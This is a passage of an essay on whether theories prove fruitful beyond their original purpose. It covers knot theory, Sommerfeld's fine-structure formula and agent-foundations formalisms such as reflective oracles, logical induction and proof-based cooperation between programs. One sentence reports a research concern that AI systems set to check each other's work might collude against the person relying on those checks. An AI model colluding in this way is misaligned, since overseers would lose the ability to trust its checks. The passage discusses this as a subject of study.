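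Biologists found a use for knot theory too, because some enzymes cut and rejoin loops of DNA and leave them knotted or linked. Claus Ernst and De Witt Sumners studied one that can act several times before it releases the DNA. In 1990 they proved that, if the enzyme does the same thing each time, the products of its first three rounds determine how it changes the strands. They also showed that the fourth round should then produce a particular six-crossing knot, which biologists had already seen in experiments. This is a structural transfer because the conclusion about the fourth round comes from the theorem, and the experiments could have shown a different knot.

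These uses don't support Kelvin's theory of atoms, because Tait's classification never relied on it. A knot with seven crossings is the same knot in a vortex, a molecule or a piece of string. The vortex theory gave Tait a reason to study knots, but it may only have sped up their study, since Carl Friedrich Gauss and Johann Listing had already taken an interest in them. The case therefore neither undermines nor supports realism.

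Kelvin correctly saw that a knot can survive a great deal of bending and stretching. Whether a knotted vortex stays knotted depends on the fluid. In 2013 Dustin Kleckner and William Irvine made knotted vortices in water, which has friction, and the vortices untied themselves.

### The fine structure of hydrogen

Hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, called spectral lines. In 1913 Bohr explained them by proposing that the electron moves in fixed orbits and gives off light when it jumps from one to another. However, some of the lines turn out to be pairs when examined closely. Bohr tried correcting his circular orbits for relativity, but this accounted for only a third of the discrepancy.

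In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits, which required two whole numbers instead of one. The first, n_φ, counts units of angular momentum, and the second, n_r, measures the electron's motion towards and away from the nucleus. Without relativity, the energy depends only on their sum, so the ellipses add nothing. With relativity, the electron gets heavier as it speeds up near the nucleus, and its energy becomes

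E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n_r + √(n_φ² − α²))²),

where m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light and α is a constant, about 1/137. For the second level of hydrogen, the sum of the two numbers is 2. The circle (n_r = 0, n_φ = 2) and the ellipse (n_r = 1, n_φ = 1) then differ in energy by about one part in 75,000.

In 1928 Paul Dirac's quantum theory of the electron produced exactly the same formula. But electrons have no such orbits in Dirac's theory, and physicists attribute the splitting to the electron's *spin*, a built-in angular momentum that nobody had proposed in 1916. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

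The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancel. Keppeler, in *Torus quantization for spinning particles*, shows how. Sommerfeld should have added ½ to each of his whole numbers because electrons behave like waves, and then added or subtracted another ½ because they have spin, which gives a whole number again. Correcting only the first mistake makes the splitting of the second level about 2.7 times too wide. The cancellation is special to hydrogen-like atoms, and Keppeler calls it "a freak of nature". Keppeler's method also gives the correct number of states at each energy, which Sommerfeld's did not.

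In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory*, Vickers wrote that a realist explanation was "almost certainly impossible", but he changed his mind in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (2018). He first argues that in the simpler theory, without relativity, adding ½ to both quantum numbers makes no difference to the energies, so omitting it cannot be cancelling another mistake. He then argues that spin in Dirac's theory appears when one makes quantum mechanics relativistic, so it is not a separate assumption that one can leave out. Similarly, the ellipse turns slowly when one makes Sommerfeld's orbits relativistic. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn had shown that spin and this turning play closely corresponding roles in the calculations.

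Vickers is right that the two theories have a lot in common, but his first step doesn't work in the relativistic case, where the ½ does matter. He replies that Keppeler uses an approximation in which "spin" doesn't mean what it means in Dirac's theory. Even so, Keppeler's calculation makes it fairly clear that Sommerfeld got the allowed values of the electron's two kinds of motion right by luck. The calculation uses Sommerfeld's function to get the energy from those motions, so that part of his theory was sound.

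Sommerfeld's success was also less complete than the formula suggests. The formula gives the energy levels, but predicting the spectral lines also requires knowing which jumps between them occur. Vickers reports that physicists tried six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, which differed only in which jumps they allowed, and that none fitted all the data.

In *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, Schindler uses Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits to argue that Bohr's atom, McMullin's favourite example, did not improve by shedding simplifications. McMullin thought ellipses were bound to be added because bodies normally follow them under an inverse-square attraction. But an electron in Bohr's atom already broke the normal laws by circling without losing energy. Sommerfeld also kept the circular orbits and considered them the most likely. He and Bohr wrote about ellipses only as a way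 to fit the observed spectral lines.

Schindler's objection works less well against an earlier change to Bohr's model. Bohr had first treated the nucleus as fixed, which implied that certain lines of ionised helium should have exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding hydrogen lines. The measured ratio was 4.0016, and Bohr obtained this value by letting the nucleus move slightly. Newton had made the same correction for the sun, and modern quantum mechanics keeps it. So McMullin's argument fits the one change that simply removed a simplification, but not the more celebrated ones.

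### How false theories help

Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, thinks that even the best theories contain idealisations or other false assumptions. In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, he explains how false models can be useful. One that captures the largest effects, for instance, lets researchers see what is left over. Suppose that genes A and B get separated in 10% of egg cells, as do genes B and C. A model that treats these events as independent predicts that both will happen in 1% of egg cells. Geneticists usually find fewer, and the shortfall shows that one exchange between chromosomes makes another nearby less likely.

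Bohr and Sommerfeld's model of the atom turned out to be false, but its failure in magnetic fields helped lead physicists to electron spin. The model explained how a magnetic field splits the spectral lines of some atoms, but it failed for others, and physicists tried one repair after another. In 1924 Wolfgang Pauli concluded that the electron must have a property with two possible values. The next year George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit interpreted this property as spin. Taken literally, their picture had the electron's surface moving faster than light, but it accounted for the splitting that the earlier model had not explained.

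The fine-structure formula had the opposite effect, because it left no discrepancy to explain. Its agreement with Friedrich Paschen's measurements of helium in 1916 persuaded most physicists that the theory of hydrogen was complete. In 1926 Bohr wrote that without such an exact match, physicists would not have been tempted to apply mechanics so crudely.

Some of Sommerfeld's work had uses he did not plan. Physicists still use his rules for choosing orbits, with the ½ added where needed, to estimate the energies of systems whose equations they can't solve exactly. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld* (2025) uses such methods to connect his results to the modern equations. In 1952 Lars Onsager applied similar rules to electrons in metals, which helped physicists map how those electrons move. These uses are better evidence of insight than the exact formula for hydrogen, because they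 don't depend on two mistakes cancelling.

Unplanned fruitfulness can therefore be a sign of insight even when a theory is false, but the insight may not concern what the theory was about. Carnot understood the limits on engines without understanding heat. The success of knot theory shows that Tait had found a good subject, which would be just as good if Kelvin had never thought about atoms. Sommerfeld found a real connection between orbits and energy levels, although electrons do not follow his orbits. In each case, the later uses support only the reasoning they share with the original theory, and one has to examine the steps of the derivations to identify that reasoning.

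## Reflective oracles and beliefs about other players

Agent foundations is a much younger subject than thermodynamics or knot theory, so its formalisms have had less time to find uses elsewhere. One of them, the reflective oracle, was built for game theory and has been used to solve a problem in that field that had been open for more than twenty years. Because the problem belongs to the field the oracle was built for, this is a weaker example of unplanned fruitfulness than a use in another field would be.

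### Predicting someone who is predicting you

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power, neither uses random numbers, and each has the other's source code. If the first program is going to choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But the first can predict that too, and will choose tails. No pair of choices is consistent with both programs predicting correctly, and if each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

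Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomise, but they treat players as special objects that have to be listed in the description of a game. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of the world, which an agent predicts the same way it predicts rocks or clouds. More computing power is not enough for this, because even a program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, cannot in general predict other programs that use the same device.

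### The oracle

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may use random numbers, and a probability q. The oracle answers

- 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability greater than q;
- 0 if M outputs 1 with a probability less than q;
- 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities, if M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly q.

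Now suppose M queries the oracle about its own output, with q = ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is less than ½, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so x = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If x is greater than ½, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so x = 0, which is also a contradiction.
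- If x is ½, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

So the only consistent answer is a fair coin flip, which makes M's output random but does not make the oracle wrong. If M asks about q = 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3 and M outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

A player can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

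(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2,

where the payoffs are averages. This is more than ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the player asks the oracle about E with q = ½ and does what it answers.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, let winning be worth 1, and let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's program then outputs 1 with probability t, and the second player's with probability 1 − s. If t were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and t would be 0. If t were below ½, similar reasoning would make t equal 1. So t must be ½, which means the second player randomises, and this requires s to be ½ too. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in any game, players who choose in this way are at a Nash equilibrium if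 and only if the oracle answers their questions as the definition requires.

It is not obvious that any oracle can meet the definition for infinitely many programs at once. The proof treats an oracle as a list of probabilities, one for each question:

1. Take any list, and work out how every program would behave if the oracle answered according to it.
2. Write down the lists that would be correct about that behaviour. There may be several, because any probability is correct for a question exactly on the boundary.
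3. A reflective oracle is a list that is among its own corrections.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem applies because the random answers cover the range between "always 0" and "always 1". Nash's 1950 proof that equilibria exist used the ordinary version of the theorem.

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could calculate how the oracle would answer a question about that machine, and then do the opposite every time. The machine's behaviour would be certain, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, but its prediction would be wrong.

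### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates these beliefs by the rules of probability and does whatever then seems best. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players will learn to predict one another and eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs meet this condition if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the actual strategies some positive probability, however small.

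The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs about the others, whose strategies are also best responses to beliefs. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies such that a player whose beliefs cover the whole set has a best response that is also in the set.

Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses were easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about opponents who use these strategies is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

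Larger sets of strategies usually fail because responding well to many strategies takes more computing power than following any one of them. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every computable environment but is not computable itself, so it gives no probability to a world that contains another AIXI.

John Nachbar published results in 1997 and 2005 that made a general solution look unlikely. For a broad class of repeated games, he proved that no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

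- Players learn to predict one another.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the set.
- For every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, solved the problem with the set of all strategies that a program can follow if it has access to a reflective oracle. The argument has three steps:

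1. Some programs never finish, so the probabilities of their possible actions add up to less than 1. The oracle's answers about such a program assign the missing probability, so every program defines a complete strategy.
2. One can list all these programs and give each a positive weight. A program with the oracle can compute the resulting mixture of strategies, so a player's beliefs about the others are themselves within the reach of the set.
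3. A program with the oracle can also find a best response to the mixture. It can calculate how good each action is as precisely as it likes, which is enough unless two actions are exactly equal. In that case no calculation would ever settle the matter, but the oracle still gives an answer, and either answer is fine.

This set lacks the third of Nachbar's properties. It contains a strategy that works like the contrarian machine. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action that this strategy avoids. The random answers that keep the oracle consistent also keep Nachbar's theorem from applying to the set, although nobody introduced them for that purpose.

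Leike and colleagues also showed that a program can approach a reflective oracle in the limit. The program starts with rough guesses at the answers to the first few questions, then adds questions and precision. At each stage it checks the guesses by running the programs the questions are about for longer, and it backtracks when it finds no consistent way to continue. The answers converge, but the program can never determine how close they are to their final values.

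Players who do not know what game they are in can still get stuck. Suppose one player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But if both are convinced that any change would earn them nothing from then on, neither will experiment. Leike and colleagues avoided this with *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Players who do this come to play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

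In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2016 solution focused on Thompson sampling and did not include a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns players who always do what seems best. They supplied that proof. They also used the oracle to repair a theory of agents that predict their own future actions instead of planning them. Elliot Catt, Hutter and others, who proposed the theory in 2023, assumed that the agent's strategy was among those it considered possible but gave no set of strategies for which this was true.

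### New users

The most independent use of reflective oracles so far is in multi-agent learning. Most reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour using past rewards. This works badly when the other agents are also learning, because their past behaviour is then a poor guide to what they will do next. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead propose agents that predict the future. Each agent also predicts its own actions, so its choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do.

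For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that believes its opponent will make the same choice with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. It therefore cooperates if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. In classical game theory, a player's own choice is not evidence about the other player's, so defecting always has the higher expected payoff.

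Meulemans and colleagues defined a new kind of equilibrium for such agents and proved that the agents converge to it if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. They then used reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe. This is structural transfer because the construction relies on the mathematics of reflective oracles, not just the terminology.

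Twelve of the thirteen authors belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and the other, Hutter, is at Google DeepMind. None lists an affiliation with MIRI, where Fallenstein and Taylor worked on the first paper. One team member has said that the team was mainly interested in multi-agent learning, and came to AIXI and reflective oracles because a coherent theory was so hard to formalise. Another said the team's influences included Kalai and Lehrer, the earlier work on reflective oracles, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant were MIRI researchers, so the team came to the oracle partly through agent foundations.

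Reflective oracles also have a more surprising use that involves no other players. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's method of prediction, which favours hypotheses with shorter programs, can fail to learn a rule as simple as "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it". The failure occurs when someone uses the method's own forecasts to choose odd-numbered bits that work against it. Rescaling the method's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this for rules that determine a bit exactly. It remained unclear whether the rescaled method also learns rules that give only a probability, such as "each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it 80% of the time".

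Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a version of the method with a reflective oracle learns both kinds of rule. The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With the oracle, this is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so the predictor's total error cannot exceed the hypothesis's by more than a fixed amount. The same argument shows that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time. The result does not settle the question for the ordinary method.

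### How much of this was unplanned

The 2015 paper is subtitled "A Foundation for Classical Game Theory", so its results about Nash equilibrium were the original purpose. Fallenstein and colleagues also proposed applying the oracle to Solomonoff's method, so Kusum's general subject was a planned application. The specific puzzle about selected bits played no part in the design, but Wyeth was one of Kusum's mentors, and the answer is to a modified version of the question.

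The solution to the grain of truth problem is the best candidate for an unplanned success of reflective oracles. The problem was already 22 years old when the first paper on reflective oracles appeared in 2015, but that paper considers only games played once and does not mention it, so the solution seems to be use-novel. But the problem is hardly different in kind from the oracle's original purpose, since both concern players who must predict one another. Two of the three people who solved it had also helped to invent the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues mostly had no part in that earlier work, but they too want agents to treat other players as part of the world, which is what the oracle was for.

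The makers had little freedom in how they defined the oracle, which is better evidence of insight. An oracle that predicts programs must be right when a probability is clearly above or below q, and the contrarian machine forces it to answer at random on the boundary. Later authors changed some details, mainly how the oracle treats programs that never finish, but kept this core. The definition has few adjustable parts and solves a problem on which economists had mostly proved impossibility results, so it probably captures something real. However, much of what it captures was already in Nash's work, including the use of a fixed point to end the regress.

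A sceptic could add that the oracle solves the players' hardest problem, which is predicting each other. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road and want to choose the same one. Some reflective oracles make both always choose left, others make both always choose right, and others make both choose at random. The drivers coordinate only because they consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people, though they find it sensible for a single agent predicting itself and perhaps for members of a common culture.

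The solution also depends on exact ties. In Matching Pennies, a player who does whatever seems best has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that when payoffs include a tiny random amount, such ties almost never occur and the players fail to learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because they allow only payoffs that a program can compute, and because the oracle's answers about programs that never finish can shift the players' beliefs until the two actions seem exactly equally good. Their approach is mathematically legitimate, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to players with noisy payoffs.

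Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they hope it will lead to practical methods. The approximations come with no guarantee of how close they are, so a real agent could not know when to trust one. The theory describes beliefs that would be consistent if players had them, but not how players with limited computing power could acquire them. It is also unknown whether other solutions to the grain of truth problem would look much like reflective oracles. If very different constructions worked as well, the 2016 solution would be weaker evidence that this definition is the right one.

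## Other agent foundations formalisms outside their original use

Researchers in agent foundations have built several formalisms besides reflective oracles, and people have since done further work with most of them. How much a later use reveals about a formalism depends on who made it and why:

- *Planned application*: somebody uses the formalism for a job its makers proposed.
- *Reuse by the same authors*: the makers or their close colleagues take it to a problem they had not mentioned.
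- *Outside uptake*: other people adopt it because it helps with a problem they already had.

Adoption by outsiders is the best evidence that a formalism offers insight. Its developers already know it and look for problems that suit it, whereas outsiders usually prefer tools they already know and need a reason to switch. Meulemans and colleagues' use of reflective oracles for multi-agent learning comes close to outside adoption, although they learned of the oracles partly through agent foundations.

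### Logical induction

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so by the laws of probability anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of it too. But nobody can be certain of it before calculating the digit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out to explain how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet had time to settle.

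"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. For every sentence of a formal language, there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and will buy or sell at that price, while a theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved sentences. A *trader* is a program that runs in polynomial time and decides what to buy and sell. Its net worth on a given day has one possible value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

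Suppose, for example, that the price of some sentence falls towards zero although nobody can ever disprove it. A trader can buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and each might still pay $1. A logical inductor can't be exploited in this way, so its price can approach zero only for sentences that can be disproved. Similar trading strategies force the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" towards 10 cents for large n, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

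Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. For any trader, one can find prices at which it can't gain by trading. The proof combines all the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can't gain.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical claims. The researchers designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others followed, including calibration and a justified trust in one's own future beliefs. Getting ten properties from two is good evidence that the definition is more than a patchwork. However, the researchers had already published attempts to achieve some of the ten separately, and would presumably have dropped a criterion that didn't produce them. All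 ten also concern the problem the definition was made for.

*Logical Induction* proposes that logical inductors could replace the all-knowing reasoners of game theory and economics, inspire new ways of combining predictions, help with guarantees for AI systems that reason about themselves, and open new questions about which systems can trust their own proofs. This list is so broad that few later uses could count as unplanned. The paper also says that logical inductors are not for practical use, since the algorithm is extremely slow and nobody can compute how fast the prices converge. Andrew Critch, one of its coauthors, later acknowledged in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computing a task needs. An economist who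 wanted to model a player with limited computing power would need both.

### From beliefs to choices

The closest thing to a working descendant is the theory of choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). Suppose one option pays 60 cents and another pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. Under standard decision theory, an agent should calculate the digit, but that is probably impossible in practice, and a sensible agent would take the 60 cents.

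In their theory, an agent faces a series of such choices, and in each round it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

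An auction produces such an agent. Hypotheses bid for control of each round. The winner pays the amount of reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

The theory also handles agents whose choices other players can predict. Suppose a sure option pays 1/2, and a second option pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the sure option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything, including its own choice, would always prefer the option it was not going to take, which is a contradiction. But the hypothesis "take the sure option and expect 1/2" is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 1/2 or above. Its average reward must then also reach 1/2, which is possible only if it takes the sure option almost every time.

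Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone, each agent only needs to test hypotheses that promise more than 3. If both test defection in the same rare rounds, each gets 1 where the hypothesis promised 5, and they go back to cooperating. But the theory doesn't predict cooperation, because the theorem also allows an agent that always cooperates to face one that defects half the time. The first then averages 1.5 and the second 4, and the first has no reason to change, because it can guarantee itself only 1.

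Oesterheld and colleagues call their theory partly inspired by logical induction, but it uses no theorem about logical inductors. It borrows the idea of measuring a reasoner against every efficient rival. They explain that the obvious approach, maximising expected reward with an inductor's probabilities, fails because the agent gets no reliable estimates for actions it never takes. The theory is a planned application of logical induction, though a fairly loose one. The developers of logical induction had listed game theory as an application, and Oesterheld's coauthor Abram Demski worked at MIRI, where logical induction was developed.

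### Forecasts by language models

Tests of whether an AI model's forecasts are consistent look like outside uptake of logical induction. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted to judge forecasts about distant events without waiting for the events. They treated a model's probabilities as market prices and calculated how much somebody could be sure of winning by betting against them. If a model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability r, the guaranteed profit is

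−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

This is zero when p + r = 1, about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and about 0.04 when both are 60%.

Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, but this depended heavily on the check. The table gives the correlation between a model's inconsistency and its forecasting error for four of the ten checks and for all ten combined.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
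|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this is only because better models are better at most things. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, not far below the combined figures. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted the answers of a small 2024 model, GPT-4o mini, to remove the guaranteed profit on a particular check. This made the forecasts more consistent on that check, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks.

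The consistency tests rely on the *Dutch book* argument, that a person with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument by the 1930s, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their logical induction criterion as a weaker version of it. The tests do not use what logical induction added, a restriction to efficient traders and prices that improve with time. The paper on the tests does not cite logical induction either, so the credit belongs to Ramsey and de Finetti.

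*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) proposes an alternative to logical induction. In logical induction, a share in a sentence that nobody can prove or disprove never pays out, so its price reflects whether somebody will *prove* the sentence more than whether it is true. The paper suggests pricing such sentences through options, or equivalently through bets on a game between a player who tries to verify the sentence and one who tries to refute it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical inductors, which learn by giving more weight to algorithms that have done well, with its own goal of an estimator that cannot predict its own errors. Both papers come from outside the team that developed logical induction, and both treat it as a serious competitor.

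A third group could have used logical induction but didn't. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) looked for a computable way to assign probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. They proved that if every provable sentence gets probability 1, and the probabilities of provably incompatible sentences add up properly, the best possible result is a program whose guesses converge on the right values without any indication of how close they are. They consider this useless for finite beings, and conclude that they are still unsure how to define a computable function that "learns *logically*". Garrabrant and colleagues, whom they do not cite, had offered one ten years earlier. A logical inductor's prices are computable every day because they only have to be consistent in the limit. But Mercier and colleagues might well have rejected it, since the prices converge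 at an unknown rate. Segall's remark that a theory's fertility depends partly on luck applies here too.

### Cooperation by proof

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but it defects against a copy whose code has one extra space. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and three others proposed a more robust program, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

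Two FairBots seem bound to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. Arithmetic is strong enough to prove this implication.
3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ.
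4. So a proof of φ exists, the FairBots find it, and they cooperate.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true things about programs.

FairBot's search can go on forever, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this version of the theory in the Lean proof language. It also settles an open question about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect.

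They then dropped the assumption that programs can read each other's code. Each program instead receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution always identifies the right program, this is the original setting, and if it is the same for every opponent, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In experiments between these extremes, more information made more cooperation possible at equilibrium. It also produced more cooperation when the mix of programs evolved according to the replicator equation from biology.

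Duclaux and colleagues are mostly at ETH Zürich and had no part in the 2014 work, so new people have picked up the formalism. They still use it to study the original problem of how programs that know about each other behave. Their main concern is that AI systems assigned to check each other's work might collude, which is cooperation that harms the person relying on the checks.

Löb proved his theorem to answer Leon Henkin's question about a sentence that asserts its own provability, a problem that did not involve games. The theorem turned out to supply the central step of the FairBot argument. Its assumptions hold there exactly, so this is structural transfer from logic to game theory. Programs can also cooperate without searching for proofs. Levine describes programs that run their opponent's code instead. To stop two of them from simulating each other forever, each acts without simulating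 with some small probability. If that probability is 10%, the chain of simulations is about ten programs long on average.

### Factored sets

Scott Garrabrant introduced *finite factored sets* in 2021 as a way to infer temporal order from statistical data. They describe each possible state of the world by a list of independent choices, called factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factor, and X comes before Y if X's history is contained in Y's. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

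For example, suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1 and that a large sample gives these frequencies:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% |

When X and Y are correlated and are the only two variables, the usual methods cannot determine which causes the other. Let Z be 0 when X and Y are equal and 1 when they differ. Z is 0 in 10% of cases, X is 0 in 10%, and both are 0 in 1%, so X and Z are independent. Y is not independent of either. The simplest account is that X and Z come from separate factors and Y is computed from both, so X comes before Y.

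Causal graphs, the standard tool developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, give the same answer if somebody thinks to add Z. Factored sets consider every variable definable from the data, including those fully determined by other variables. In 2024 Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer and several co-authors extended the idea to *factored space models*, which describe a system at several levels of detail at once. Some of the co-authors were new to the project, but Garrabrant was not, and causal inference was the original purpose, so this too is a planned application.

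### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe completely. Bayesian learners usually need a grain of truth in their beliefs, which is hard to guarantee when the world contains the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For instance, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it" is the set of all distributions that obey this rule, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest average reward under the least favourable distribution in the set.

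In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already derived this rule for single decisions from axioms in 1989. Kosoy and Appel added a way to update on evidence that keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. They also wanted a theory of learning, and have since proved results about *regret*, the amount a learner loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays an average that an adversary can set anywhere between 40 and 60 cents, and another always averages 50. A player who knew this would choose the second machine and be sure of about 50 cents a play. A good learner's total shortfall from that standard grows more slowly than the number of plays, so its average shortfall per play approaches zero.

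In 2025 Appel and Kosoy characterised the sets of hypotheses for which the shortfall grows no faster than the number of plays raised to some power below 1. This is learning theory, but Appel and Kosoy made the formalism themselves and the work was part of their plan for it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how much computation problems like the slot-machine one require. It cites work on reflective oracles and Löbian cooperation, so it probably comes from people who know agent foundations well.

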